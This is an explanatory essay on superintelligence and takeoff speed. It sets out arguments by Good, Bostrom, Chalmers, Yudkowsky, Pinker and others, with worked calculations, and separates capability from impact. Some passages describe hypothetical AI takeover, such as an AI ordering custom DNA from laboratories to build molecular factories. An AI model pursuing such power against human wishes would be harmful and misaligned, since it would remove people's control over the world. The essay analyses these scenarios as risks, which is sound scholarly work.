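# Superintelligence, rapid takeoff, and the difference between capability and impact

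## What superintelligence, takeoff, capability and impact mean

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026. Researchers disagree about how soon one would follow the first AI of roughly human ability, and about what it could do. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting a sudden change. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could improve itself. Both sides now take much of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

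### Three separate claims

Arguments about superintelligence often combine three claims into one prediction. The possibility claim is that machines can become superintelligent. The takeoff claim is that they would do so rapidly, going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in months or less. The impact claim is that the world would then change about as fast as the systems improved. Each claim needs its own evidence, and well-informed people differ on how many they accept.

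The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts the possibility claim but doubts the takeoff claim. He sees no mysterious mechanism behind human abilities that a machine could not in principle reproduce. He is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who expect AI to improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts predict, and who expect the resulting superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful. But he knows of no knockdown argument for the sceptics' view, so he thinks they have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right.

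One can also accept the takeoff claim and reject the impact claim. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an argument for rejecting the impact claim. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, however fast AI methods improve, because it takes time to build applications and get people and organisations to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a rapid takeoff themselves, but someone who does could adopt their reasoning about impact unchanged.

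Others accept the impact claim in full. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This does not require superintelligence, since an AI could stand in for human researchers without being much better than the best of them. So a person might expect very fast change in the world without taking a position on superintelligence.

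### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters, according to a guide written for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*. A chess program that beats every human player is therefore not superintelligent, and a system that proved hard theorems but could not run a business would not be either.

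The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", offers one way to quantify "greatly". A superintelligence's lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional, on almost every kind of mental work. If the median professional scored 100 on a test and the best human 130, a superintelligence would have to score 190. This is more precise than "greatly", but it presupposes a scale for comparing such gaps, and for many kinds of work nobody has one. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection, that intelligence is not a single power that a system could simply have more and more of.

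The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves as more are added or they are organised better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot do in any amount of time. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three kinds to ways of being a better baker, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

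The forms suit different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Large collectives do best where the work splits into parts that members can finish independently. Communication slows them down, and companies and governments often react more slowly than the individuals in them. In his earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from the category because they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His book allows a collective to qualify, but only if it vastly outperforms every existing organisation across many general fields.

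Bostrom treats the three forms as equivalent in the long run because any one of them could eventually build the other two. Over a few months, though, they differ greatly. A very fast mind would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, while a mind of better quality might choose its experiments so well that it needed fewer of them. The collective form is probably the easiest to reach with software, because anyone with enough chips can copy a program as often as they like.

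### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He chose these classes with people's ability to respond in mind. In a slow takeoff, governments could train experts, negotiate treaties and correct their mistakes. In a moderate one, they would have to rely largely on the institutions they already had. A fast takeoff would be over before anyone could deliberate, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

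Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff "fast" if it takes months, weeks or days and "slow" if it takes years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by theirs. A rapid takeoff, meaning one that takes months or less, is close to their "fast" and covers both Bostrom's fast category and the shorter takeoffs in his moderate one.

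Definitions of takeoff also differ in their end point, and this difference is substantive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord end takeoff either when AI far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas, or when AI does almost all economically productive work. The second end point measures impact, so anyone who uses it and forecasts a takeoff of months is also claiming, perhaps without noticing, that AI will take over almost all productive work within months of takeoff starting.

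The people who take rapid takeoff most seriously don't treat it as certain either. The AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025 varied widely. In some, the step from AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to superintelligence took months, while in others progress stalled until developers could add more computing power. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, measured from an earlier point, the full automation of coding inside an AI project. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The group has shortened its forecasts since then.

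### Capability, power and impact

Capability is what a system can do when given a task and the means to carry it out. Power is the ability to change the world as one chooses. It depends on capability, resources, access, and whether other people consent or resist. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They regard power as what is at stake in arguments about AI, though most writers talk about intelligence. Impact is what changes in science, the economy or society because people use a capability.

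An AI system has the capability to design a drug for a disease if it reliably produces good molecules when a company supplies the data and computing time. Chemists then have to make the molecule, biologists have to test it in cells and animals, volunteers have to agree to take it, and a regulator has to approve it for sale. Designing the molecule gives the AI no authority over any of these people, so it has capability but not power. The company controls the laboratory and the budget, and the regulator can block the drug even though it could not have designed the molecule. Impact comes later, when factories produce the drug, doctors prescribe it and patients get better. The AI doesn't need any power of its own for this to happen, since the company can use its power to develop the drug.

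The time this takes is easy to underestimate. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the three phases of human trials:

| Phase | Main question | Typical length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
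| 3 | Does it beat the alternative, safely and at scale? | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase gives an overall success rate of six or seven percent for drugs that start phase 1. The three phases together take roughly two years at the quickest and more than six at the slowest, and the FDA then reviews the application. A system that designed only excellent molecules could push the success rate towards 100 percent. Companies would save the years they now spend on failures, but each successful drug would still have to go through its trials.

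As of October 2026, according to the tracker, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Of the earlier candidates, one ended in phase 1 and another failed in phase 2. Some of these molecules were not good enough, so the delay reflects a shortfall in capability as well as slow trials.

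### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. The standard arithmetic comes from computing, where it bears the name of Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was asking how much one gains by spreading a calculation over many processors. If a fraction *f* of the work must run at its old speed and everything else runs *P* times faster, then

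speed-up of the whole = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*P*).

Suppose a process takes 100 days and nothing can shorten 20 of them. The other 80 days can shrink as far as one likes:

| Speed-up of the other 80 days | Days for the whole process | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 times |

If a fifth of the time a process takes is fixed, the whole process can become at most five times faster, even if the rest takes no time at all. Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold speedup of the rest. For a process that takes about 100 days, going from ten times to a hundred times faster on that part saves about another week, and going beyond a hundred times saves less than a day.

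The same calculation applies to AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists delays built into every feedback loop through which AI could improve AI, and the main one for software is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. If, for illustration, each new model also required twelve months of other work by researchers, training would take up a fifth of a fifteen-month cycle. Even infinitely fast researchers could then only cut the cycle to three months.

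Someone who doubts a rapid takeoff can point to this ceiling, while someone who expects one can reply that a new generation of AI every three months is quick by any ordinary standard, and that the formula doesn't measure how large each improvement would be. The formula also assumes that the job is fixed. In practice, people reorganise work around its slow steps, and a smaller trial may be enough to show that a drug with a very large effect works. Whether a step can be shortened in this way depends on the step, and much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about which steps can be.

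### AI in December 2026, and who argues what

As of December 2026, AI systems are far more capable than most forecasters expected a few years ago. Williams collects the main evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for the software tasks that the best systems complete half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. During 2026, AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, with a computer-checked proof. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. Sceptics have a poor record on such questions. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven track records gave a 2.3%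 chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. This evidence is about capability, and it bears only indirectly on the takeoff claim and hardly at all on the impact claim.

Good and Bostrom argued that takeoff could be rapid, and researchers at Forethought and the AI Futures Project, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", have more recently turned that argument into quantitative models. Pinker disputes the argument's concept of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the inference from capability to power, and would do so even if AI kept improving without limit.

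## The argument that superhuman AI would rapidly improve itself

Most arguments for a rapid takeoff come from one paragraph in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, and Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass people, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good sketched his own idea in 1959, but later writers quote the 1965 version.

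### Good's argument, step by step

Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. If people designed this machine, then the machine, as a better designer, could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later quotations leave out this condition, though the novelist Vernor Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

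The early steps are hard to fault, because anything better than people at every intellectual activity is by definition better at engineering. The later steps have gaps. Good compared the machine with any single person, but thousands of people build an AI system, using tools and results from thousands more. A machine that outdid each of them separately might not outdo all of them together, although many copies of it might. Good also didn't explain why each improvement should be as large as the one before, or how long each would take. He was wrong in thinking it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but that mistake concerns when the process would start, not how it would go.

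### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. He argues that people will build AI as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop it from happening.

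Chalmers's argument for getting from human-level AI to something better relies on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning usually qualify, because engineers can improve a program or a learning algorithm. Biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, making a computer simulation of a brain more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the brain.

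To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and after 49 generations the AI is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10% leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the AIs would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

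Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he thinks the thesis plausible. He notes that fairly small differences in design ability among humans can produce very large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive at best, because Turing built on other people's mathematics, and we can't infer from a comparison between two humans whether returns would hold up twenty generations beyond the human range. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the required growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people, or the AI systems themselves, don't want to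 build successors.

Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that general intelligence exists. This version requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, since better programmers can build better programmers. Other abilities then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming, or with the ability to build systems that have them. An explosion in programming might therefore lead to one in mathematics but not in wisdom or diplomacy. Chalmers treats the strength of these correlations as an open question. His restatement partly anticipates Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single power.

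However, Chalmers's argument does not establish that takeoff would be rapid. He defines "soon after" as "within decades", although he would not find "within years" unreasonable. If each of 49 generations took three months, the time it takes to train a leading model, the hundredfold gain would take about twelve years. For takeoff to happen within months, each generation would have to bring a larger gain or take less time.

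*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how much the length of each step matters, and retells a thought experiment by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling will take them one year, then six months, then three. After four years their speed would be infinite, but only because the time per step shrinks towards zero. If there is any minimum time for a step, capability cannot become infinite in a finite period, no matter how much each step adds. It can still grow faster than exponentially, so people could still experience the takeoff as explosive.

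### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reduces the question to two quantities:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little gain. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative because there are no agreed units for any of its three terms. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. At what he calls the crossover, the system starts to supply most of it, and from then on any gain in intelligence also increases the effort going into the next gain.

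A small example shows what follows. Give a system past the crossover an intelligence score of 100, let its optimisation power equal its score, and set recalcitrance at 10. In the first round it gains 100/10 = 10 points. What happens later depends on how recalcitrance changes as the score rises:

| Recalcitrance when the score doubles | Score after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
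| Halves | 180 | 613 | About 1.6 million |
| Stays the same | 161 | 259 | 418 |
| Doubles | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Quadruples | 143 | 175 | 202 |

The system improves itself in every row. With constant recalcitrance, its score grows exponentially, by 10% a round, which would be very fast if a round took an hour and rather slow if it took a year. When recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of the score, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and the system gains ten points each round. Researchers estimate the returns to AI research to find out which row is closest to the truth.

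Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around human level, partly because a project that had reached that level could buy more computers and run more copies of its AI. An AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could also absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Bostrom also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks enormous to humans but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, AI could cross it quickly. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, though he acknowledged that no change that large and fast had ever happened before.

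Some of these reasons are weaker now, though the advantage of copying remains. Developers now train their models on much of the public internet from the start, using huge numbers of chips, so an AI will already have done this reading by the time it reaches human level. A reader made this objection in 2014 in the discussion below *Superintelligence 6*.

*Superintelligence 6* also questions whether the crossover would come soon after AI reaches human level, and gives an example of how weak the feedback can be before then. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool must take over a large part of its makers' work before its improvements noticeably speed up the next ones. Bostrom expected a promising project to attract enough money and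 talent to reach the crossover. But the guide checked one precedent, renewable energy, and found surprisingly little relationship between surges in public funding and the technology's progress. One precedent is weak evidence, but it counts against assuming that more effort quickly produces more progress.

### Yudkowsky's argument from reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. His example is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so their number grew. It took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If each neutron had led on average to 1.0006 immediate ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.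 Yudkowsky uses the reaction only to show that growth depends on both the return and how soon it can be reinvested.

An AI's self-improvement would stall if each small gain required ever more computing power, and would continue steadily if its returns were like those of the world economy. Yudkowsky expects much higher returns on short timescales, because an AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

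His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, yet each advance did not take ten times as long as the one before. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the large difference in ability did not require a hundredfold increase in size. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, our ancestors could have done the same thinking with smaller brains as brains became more efficient. Instead brains grew, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used.

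An AI could use each improvement to find the next, whereas natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation. Yudkowsky argues that if an unintelligent process made steady progress, one that became more intelligent as it went along should accelerate. He expects an AI left to itself either to get stuck or to undergo an intelligence explosion, with only a narrow range in between. As of 2026, AI systems help write the code for their successors and run experiments to improve them, but people still direct the work. Yudkowsky's argument allows for such a period but implies that it would be short.

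Yudkowsky himself raises the best objection to this argument. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but no single human brain achieved this. Language and writing let millions of people accumulate knowledge over centuries. If that explains most of the difference, humanity advanced by crossing a threshold once, and a better brain need not bring another such advance. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to be 99% of the way across such a threshold, and that AI systems able to copy skills directly from one another might share knowledge far better than we do. This is a good reason to think that minds can surpass the human level, but it is weak evidence about how quickly AI would do so, since the evolutionary record stops at humans and measures success in leaving descendants, not skill at designing minds. Yudkowsky concedes that we can infer very little about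 quantities from the evidence on brain size.

### What the loop needs

Good started with a machine that was superhuman at everything, which Yudkowsky considers far more than necessary, since natural selection produced humans without being able to write a computer science paper. He suggests that the most the process could require is many fast copies of an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, all working on AI. If they could not design something better than themselves, neither could people. Such an AI could be excellent at computer science but bad at charming or manipulating people. Chalmers likewise allows that the process could in principle start with a system below human level overall, as long as it was good at improving itself.

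A takeoff could begin while AI still had obvious weaknesses outside AI research, so pointing to those weaknesses does not refute the argument. But superhuman ability at AI research would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed there, each decade of progress at the old pace would take a year, which would be a dramatic change but not an explosion. For research to keep accelerating, each year's progress must improve the AI's research ability by more than it makes the next idea harder to find.

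### One project or the whole economy

People who expect a takeoff also disagree about who would take part in it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this online in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thinks that one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Hanson expects many AI systems to trade with one another and copy each other's improvements, so that the whole world economy speeds up. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson still expects growth fast enough to double world output in somewhere between a month and a year.

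The disagreement depends on how easily improvements spread. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees could not adopt human genes, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the chimpanzees' case if projects keep secrets, if their designs are too different to share parts, and above all if returns are so high that a seven-day lead becomes decisive. He grants that sharing among open-source chess programs sped up their progress, and that this moved him towards Hanson's view. Yudkowsky had also been impressed by how varied and incompatible AI designs were, but leading models now use broadly similar ones, which favours Hanson's view on this point.

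In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of about 3% a year, output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Christiano considered a slow takeoff more likely because he expected people to build slightly worse AIs and use them profitably before anyone built an extremely capable one. His definition is based on economic output, so it concerns impact as well as capability, and a takeoff that is "slow" in his sense could still include a jump in capability within months.

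### The stages of AI 2027

The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, dates each stage of the loop and gives a multiplier for how much faster a company's algorithms improve than they would if its researchers had no AI. At a multiplier of 25, a company makes almost a year's worth of ordinary progress in two weeks. The last column below uses Amdahl's formula to show the largest share of the research process that could stay at its old speed if the multiplier is to be possible.

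| Stage | What the AI does | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Most that could stay at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Programs as well as a company's best engineer, faster and in many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all the intellectual work of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 | 0.4% |
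| Superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best humans at every intellectual task | December 2027 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

Two of the stages concern only AI research, which fits the point that the loop doesn't need superhuman ability in every domain. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each stage to the next, then shortened that time according to the multipliers. A gap that would take humans ten years to close would take under five months at a multiplier of 25 and about two weeks at 250.

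The dates depend heavily on the multipliers, which are judged rather than measured. The early multipliers allow for some waiting, but those for the last stage require almost every step to speed up, unless the AI can choose experiments well enough to need far fewer of them. The later multipliers therefore depend on how much judgement can substitute for experiments.

### Takeoff without omnipotence

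The argument doesn't require a superintelligence to be all-powerful. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, and says only that humans are unlikely to be near the limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, replied to a critic of Bostrom in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, denying that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

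Of these writers, Yudkowsky comes closest to claiming that a superhuman AI would be omnipotent. He argues that a mind cleverer than ours would look for opportunities we don't know about, perhaps including gaps in our knowledge of physics, so people cannot reliably judge the limits of what it could do. But he does not think we should be certain that a slightly superhuman AI would take over the universe in five seconds, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could travel through time. He also says that his case for takeoff is meant to hold without any unknown physics.

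Yudkowsky's illustrative scenario assumes that an AI would have great practical power. The AI learns to predict the structures of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom molecules, and uses the products to build molecular factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments do, but this did not lead to molecular factories. This shows that solving the scientific problem he named was only a small part of gaining the power he described. It does not refute him, because his imagined AI would be far more capable than AlphaFold.

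## Steven Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single power

Arguments for a rapid takeoff depend on the idea that intelligence is a quantity a system can have more of. Chalmers imagines each AI designing a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and Bostrom's formula uses a rate at which intelligence improves. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, denies that there is any such quantity. He thinks intelligence comes from particular mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, so nobody can extrapolate from it to a machine that solves everything.

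### From *Enlightenment Now* to the dispute of 2026

Pinker set out this objection in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book about human progress, which criticised the idea of intelligence as a boundless power. He developed it in 2022 in two exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's response. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published a month later, contains a second round, mostly about IQ and whether anyone could ever build a superintelligence.

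The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates turn a complex issue into a choice between two sides and reward clever put-downs. He offered written arguments instead. Alexander answered them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker responded on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

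In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the dispute, Robbins (2026) says that essay still treats intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir. Pinker had already mocked the idea of an "all-powerful elixir" in June 2022. His position has barely changed since 2018, while AI systems have changed enormously, so his recent critics can use evidence that did not exist when he first adopted that position.

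### The argument in steps

In the June 2022 essay that Aaronson published, Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By using information he means carrying out computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. His argument then goes as follows:

1. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal. A basketball play that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose.
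2. It also depends on the environment. The same play can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.
3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, so a system has to get its goals from outside.
4. No physical system knows every law and every detail of the world around it, so it has to rely on particular mechanisms and partial information.
5. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single quantity that could grow into the power to solve any problem.

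Pinker concludes that people will get "just better and better gadgets".

One reader of the exchange, Andrew Gauthier, objected that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A single basketball player can work out good plays under both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and look after a child. Pinker could reply that the player's brain contains many separate mechanisms. That may well be true, but then his conclusion is about how engineers would have to build a broadly able system. His premises don't rule out putting many mechanisms into one machine, or training one network that acquires them all.

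Pinker doubted that engineers would want to copy the mix of abilities that evolution happened to give people when they could build the best possible car, translator or dishwasher-emptier. He thought nobody should care whether the best driver would also make a good babysitter. Developers instead built general-purpose models, because training a model on a wide range of text gave it many useful abilities at once. The computer scientist Boaz Barak noted in the same discussion that the models of 2022 could already complete both program code and ordinary prose. He suggested calling a system a "useful general intelligence" if it would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can practise remotely. This definition is based on job performance, so it doesn't require a theory of what intelligence is.

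Pinker also complained that no logician had ever described what general intelligence would ideally consist of. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, answered with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had devised years earlier. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a measure of intelligence that goes with it:

intelligence of a system = sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

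*V* is the average reward that the system receives in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a *K* of 10 has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a *K* of 20 about a millionth.

Like Pinker, Legg and Hutter define intelligence through goals and environments, but they reduce it to a single number. That number depends heavily on the weights, which favor simpler environments. Suppose system A earns 0.9 in a ten-bit environment and 0.1 in a twenty-bit one, while system B earns 0.8 and 1.0. Across these two environments alone, A gets the higher score, although B does only slightly worse in the simple environment and ten times better in the complicated one. Anyone who cared more about the complicated environment would sensibly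 choose B. General intelligence therefore has at least one exact definition, but, much as Pinker would expect, no computer can run the algorithm that scores highest under it. That algorithm, AIXI, would have to consider every possible program.

Because Pinker separates goals from intelligence, he also dismisses some fears about the goals an AI would have. He thinks people wrongly extrapolate from humans when they imagine an intelligent tool with an alpha male's lust for domination, since natural selection gave humans their desire for power and status. Aaronson replied that an AI without any such desire could still be extremely dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours and it had the means to pursue them. People have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, usually because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them. Pinker finds it preposterous that anyone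 would give a powerful AI a single generic goal such as curing cancer, but Aaronson doubts that every organisation will always be so careful.

### The comparison with Superman

In the second exchange, which Aaronson published in July 2022, Pinker compared superintelligence to a superpower. He argued that being able to define "superpower" as flight, enormous strength, X-ray vision and near-invulnerability, and to recognise Superman, doesn't show that one advanced physiology produces all these abilities. Anabolic steroids make athletes faster and stronger, but no dose would produce Superman. People have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, but each uses its own technology. An engineer would learn nothing about aeroplanes or X-ray scanners by treating both as cases of "superpower".

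Part of the disagreement was about the word "coherent". Aaronson calls a concept coherent if people could recognise an example of it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. Pinker had called superintelligence incoherent, and he explained that he meant the word corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and only projects our imagination. This claim is weaker than it first appears, because someone can accept it and still expect machines that outperform people at one intellectual task after another.

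Aaronson offered his own comparison, the general-purpose computer. A sceptic in the nineteenth century might have laughed at the idea of one device that would let people talk to friends, play music, read books, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, because these activities have nothing obvious in common. A computer can do them all because they can all be broken down into operations on stored symbols. A list of abilities might turn out as either Pinker's comparison or Aaronson's describes. We have to examine the machines to learn which one fits AI, since we cannot learn this by analysing the word "intelligence".

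Pinker and Aaronson also disagreed about whether anything could physically be much more intelligent than a person. Aaronson pointed out that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all constrained the size of the human brain. Evolution also did not select brains for skill at number theory, so he sees no reason to think they are anywhere near the physical limit. Pinker answered that many possible things never get built. In the 1960s people predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. This is a fair warning about forecasts in general, but it fits AI poorly because companies already spend huge sums on improving general-purpose models and expect to profit from them.

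### Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its situation

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Nick Nolan, a participant in the discussion Aaronson hosted, summarised Chollet's view and said that it matched his own and Pinker's. Chollet argued that intelligence is situational and that the environment is a fundamental part of the mind. A human brain needs a human body, an upbringing and a culture full of tools before it can do anything impressive. If so, improving the brain alone would bring limited gains, and nobody could start an intelligence explosion just by giving a program better algorithms.

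Chollet's second point is that a problem-solving method makes sense only in relation to particular problems. The "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics make this precise by showing that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning or search does better than any other. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. If every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, so the visible pattern doesn't help. A program can do better than chance only by assuming that some sequences are more likely than others, and any such assumption will mislead it in some possible worlds.

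The theorems rule out a method that is best at everything, but they have little bearing on people and machines in the actual world, where problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Medicine, engineering and finance share the same logic and physics, and all contain a great deal of regularity. A system that is good at finding such regularities can do well in all three, even if it does terribly in worlds made of random digits, which have no practical importance.

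Nolan added that evolution optimised humans for picking berries, avoiding predators and living in small groups, and that we slow down when we stray from these. If that's right, human performance is easier to beat in mathematics or programming, where evolution gave us little help. Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to answer, but developers can improve an AI's surroundings as well as its algorithms. They already give models search engines, programming tools and other copies of themselves to work with. How far an AI can improve its own situation depends on its intelligence, but also on whether people give it money, laboratories and access.

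### Einstein at a thousand times normal speed

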